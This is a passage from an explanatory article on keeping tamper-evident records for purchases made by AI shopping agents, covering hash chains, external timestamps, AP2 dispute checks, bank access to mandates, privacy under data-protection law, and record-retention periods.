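> hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

A toy hash chain is easy to check by hand. It starts with 100. Each entry's hash is the previous hash times 7, plus the entry's amount in dollars, keeping only the last three digits.

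| Entry | Original hash | Hash after someone changes $54 to $45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refused, $75 | 775 | 775 |
| 2. Bought, $54 | 479 | 470 |
| 3. Bought, $31 | 384 | 321 |

If someone at the provider changes $54 to $45 but leaves the stored hashes alone, the auditor calculates 470 where the log has 479. If they also replace 479 with 470, the third hash no longer matches. To make the log consistent again, they have to recalculate every later hash too, which changes the final hash from 384 to 321. The auditor then needs something besides the log to detect the change, such as an earlier copy of the final hash.

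With the toy version, anyone could find two entries with the same hash in a minute. Real logs use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

Deleting the newest entries takes even less work. Without entry 3, the log ends in 479, which is the correct hash for two entries, and nothing in the log shows there was a third.

The provider can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to someone it doesn't control. A timestamping service signs the hash together with the date and time, without seeing the log itself. In the EU, a timestamp from a qualified provider carries a legal presumption of integrity, as Racioppi notes. The customer, the credential provider or an auditor could also keep copies. If the provider sent out the hash 384 on Friday and the log ends with the hash 479 on Monday, the log has lost an entry.

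Someone can still delete an entry without leaving a trace if it was written after the last outside copy. Racioppi concedes this and suggests shorter intervals between copies, or a second party that also signs. Completed purchases are fairly safe, since the shop and the payment companies have their own records. Refusals like entry 41 are the easiest to remove, so the provider should send the customer a copy of each one straight away.

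### Why an unchanged record can still be wrong

A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. If the customer says "model 310" and the software records "model 300", the chain shows only that nobody has altered "model 300" since. Signatures have the same limitation. Shop A's signature on a checkout proves that Shop A listed a BK-410, but not that it put one in the box. Checking whether an entry is true requires evidence from outside the log, such as the customer's own copy of the request or a photograph of the cartridge.

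Keeping a complete log is a separate problem. Mandato sends every tool call through one checkpoint, and the tools refuse connections from anywhere else. This should produce a complete log of calls to those tools, but it wouldn't include a "buy again" purchase at a shop that accepts the customer's ordinary login.

*Cedulon* (Dogru, 2026), a one-person draft standard, proposes signed spending receipts that an outsider can reconcile with an authenticated extract from the payment system's own records. This does the same job as reconciling the July card statement, but doesn't require trusting the agent provider.

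*Agent Delegation Receipts* (2026), another draft, proposes putting a hash of the operator's stated instructions in an append-only public log, along with the scope the user authorised. It claims the log makes any deviation from those instructions provable without further trust. That seems too strong, because the log records only what the operator promised, and proving a deviation also requires a reliable record of what the agent did.

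### The wrong cartridge

Now suppose the customer says that July's cartridge was the wrong one and wants the $54 back. AP2 has five checks for a dispute:

1. Repeat the shop's checks on the Checkout Mandate, including whether the order satisfies the constraints on shops and products.
2. Recalculate the hash of the signed checkout.
3. Confirm that the Checkout Receipt refers to this closed Checkout Mandate.
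4. Check that the payment belongs to the same checkout.
5. Confirm that the Payment Receipt refers to this closed Payment Mandate.

All five pass. The signed list included BK-410, the agent ordered one from Shop A for $54, and the shop and its processor accepted the order. According to AP2, the mandates can then serve as evidence of what the customer and each of the other parties saw. That claim is too strong for a purchase made in the customer's absence, because the customer saw only the open mandate in June, and only the agent saw the checkout in July.

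The checks answer whether the order matched the signed mandate. Whether the cartridge was wrong depends on what the customer means by "wrong".

| What happened | AP2's checks | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ordered a product outside the list | Check 1 fails | The mandate and the checkout |
| The list named a cartridge for another printer | All pass | The customer's words, the agent's questions and the approval screen |
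| The customer wanted only the manufacturer's own, but the list included compatible ones | All pass | The customer's words and the approval screen |
| The shop's page falsely claimed that the cartridge would fit | All pass | A copy of the page from July 6 |
| The shop sent a different cartridge from the one ordered | All pass | The packing slip or a photograph |

This evidence also helps the customer decide whom to pursue. If the shop sent the wrong box, the customer has a claim against the shop. If the agent never asked about the printer, the complaint is against the agent provider, and AP2's documents contain almost nothing about that kind of complaint.

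AP2's dispute procedure has a gap when the dispute is about price. Check 4 relies on the payment processor's rules, which require only that the payment credential belongs to this checkout. The comparison with the $60 limit is in the credential provider's rules, which the dispute procedure doesn't mention. A $75 payment could therefore pass the five checks if they are taken literally, so anyone judging the dispute should also repeat the credential provider's checks. A dispute about the $200 budget also requires the records of every earlier purchase.

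The customer may be able to return the cartridge even if the agent followed the mandate. The sample checkout in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* includes a 30-day return policy signed by the shop. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* describes a protocol that records the terms a shop offered and what the agent agreed to. This record would show whether the agent had accepted a "no returns" condition for the customer. The protocol also halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them.

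### Who can produce the documents

The customer will probably take the complaint to the bank that issued the card. According to PYMNTS, a bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large US banks, held a panel at its annual conference in November 2026 on how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to software.

| Document | Who may be able to supply it | What it contains |
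|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate and Receipt | Shopping agent, shop | The permitted shops and products, and the actual order |
| Payment Mandate and Receipt | Shopping agent, credential provider, card network, payment processor | The spending limits, amount, payee and card |
| Conversation, approval screen and refusals | Agent provider | How the terms came about, and what the agent tried to do |

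AP2 names the suppliers in the first two rows, and the card issuer isn't among them unless it also has one of those roles. Even a bank that receives the Payment Mandate learns only that the agent paid Shop A $54 under a $60 limit, since the cartridge appears in the Checkout Mandate.

The bank could use the checkout hash, which both mandates contain, to request the matching Checkout Mandate. AP2 suggests automating this but leaves the method to a later version. It also leaves retention and retrieval out of scope, so it doesn't require the shop to keep the document for a certain time or to answer the bank's request.

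Shops have a reason to keep these documents. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that, under card network rules, the bank that issued the card may shift the loss from a disputed payment to the shop's bank, and ultimately to the shop, unless the shop can show that the payment was properly authorised and authenticated. But a shop that accepted an order outside the list has an incentive not to produce the mandate, as does a provider whose agent never asked about the printer. The customer should therefore receive copies of the mandate and each receipt when they are issued. ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* also advises shoppers to save their instructions, spending limits and approvals.

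Companies can also settle access by contract, and *Who Said ‘Buy’?* recommends checking whether agreements with agent platforms provide the logs needed in a dispute. A common standard will take longer. According to Lukka, Pramod Mulani of the payments company Juspay said at an October conference that the industry was still establishing what information the payment chain needs to carry. He thought standards could emerge in 12 to 18 months.

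The bank's records are much less useful if the agent logs in with the customer's password, because the bank's systems then can't distinguish the agent from the customer (*Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, National Law Review). JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup don't allow outside agents to log in this way. Wells Fargo does, but since November 24, 2026 its terms have treated every transaction by the agent as authorised by the customer. Excellent proof of the $60 limit might still help a customer against the agent provider, but the bank would point to those terms.

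### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

A log detailed enough to settle every dispute would reveal a great deal about the customer. A record of buying ink reveals little, but the same agent may buy medicine or pay a lawyer. According to PYMNTS's account of the panel, a shopping task could also give software access to more of a bank account than the purchase requires. Anything the agent reads there could end up in its log.

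Selective disclosure protects privacy but can also hide evidence. In July, the agent hid the compatible cartridge from Shop A. If the customer later complains that the agent should have bought the $31 compatible one, somebody has to reveal the hidden entry, and Shop A can't because it has only a hash. The agent provider has to keep the hidden entries and the random text that goes with them, or nobody can prove what else was on the list.

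Permanent logs conflict more directly with data protection law in the UK and the EU, which limits how long companies may keep personal data and often lets people have it erased. Erasing an entry breaks the hash chain. Racioppi's solution is to log a hash of a sensitive value instead of the value itself. For example, the provider can store the customer's address elsewhere, with some random text to prevent guessing, and put only the hash of the two in the chain. If it later deletes the address and the random text, the chain still works and the address is unreadable.

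Once the address is deleted, nobody can prove what it was. The remaining hash may still count as personal data if the provider can link it to the customer. A log that anyone can read should contain even less, because the company can't recall other people's copies.

Names are easier to leave out, because the provider can keep them in its customer database, where it can delete them. *Mandate Evidence Specification v1* requires a customer identifier that contains no personal information, but it also has an optional field for a display name, with the example "Alice (shopping)".

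Access to the log should depend on the dispute. Shop A needs to see its own orders, and the bank needs to see the disputed payment and the mandate it was made under. The customer should be able to see everything, including the refusals. The provider's staff shouldn't be able to browse the log freely, and the log should record who opened which entries.

### How long to keep it

Financial firms already have record-keeping duties, though none of these rules was written with agents' mandates in mind.

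| Firm and rule | What it must keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| US banks, for personal accounts (Regulation E) | Evidence that they complied with the regulation | Two years |
| UK and EU payment institutions (2017 Regulations; PSD2) | Records relevant to the conditions of their licence | Five years |
| US brokers (SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4) | Each order or instruction to buy or sell securities, even if it never goes through | Three years |
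| EU investment firms (MiFID II, the EU's main investment law) | Services, transactions and communications about client orders | Five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks |

The rule for US brokers comes closest to what an agent's log should record, because it covers the terms of an order and includes orders that fail. But it applies only to orders the broker receives, and the agent provider's software may stop an order before it reaches the broker. *Who Said ‘Buy’?* asks how brokerages will meet their supervision and recordkeeping duties when agents act in customers' accounts.

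An agent provider that never holds the customer's money may fall outside all four rules. Visa's requirement to keep transaction records partly fills this gap. Racioppi also cites Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which requires automatic logging only for high-risk AI systems. An agent that buys ink is unlikely to be classed as high-risk.

The provider therefore has to choose how long to keep its records, and the time limits for complaints are a better guide than the length of the mandate. A UK customer generally has up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment. If the agent buys a last cartridge on November 30, 2026, the customer could report it as late as December 30, 2027. A provider that deleted its records when the mandate expired would have no records to show whether the payment was authorised.

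The provider needs to keep only the original request, the questions that shaped the terms, the approval screen, the mandate, the decisions and the receipts for that long. These records take up little space and settle most disputes. The provider can delete the rest of the conversation, and the pages the agent read but didn't act on, after a few weeks. If the customer complains before then, it should delete none of that customer's records until the dispute is over.
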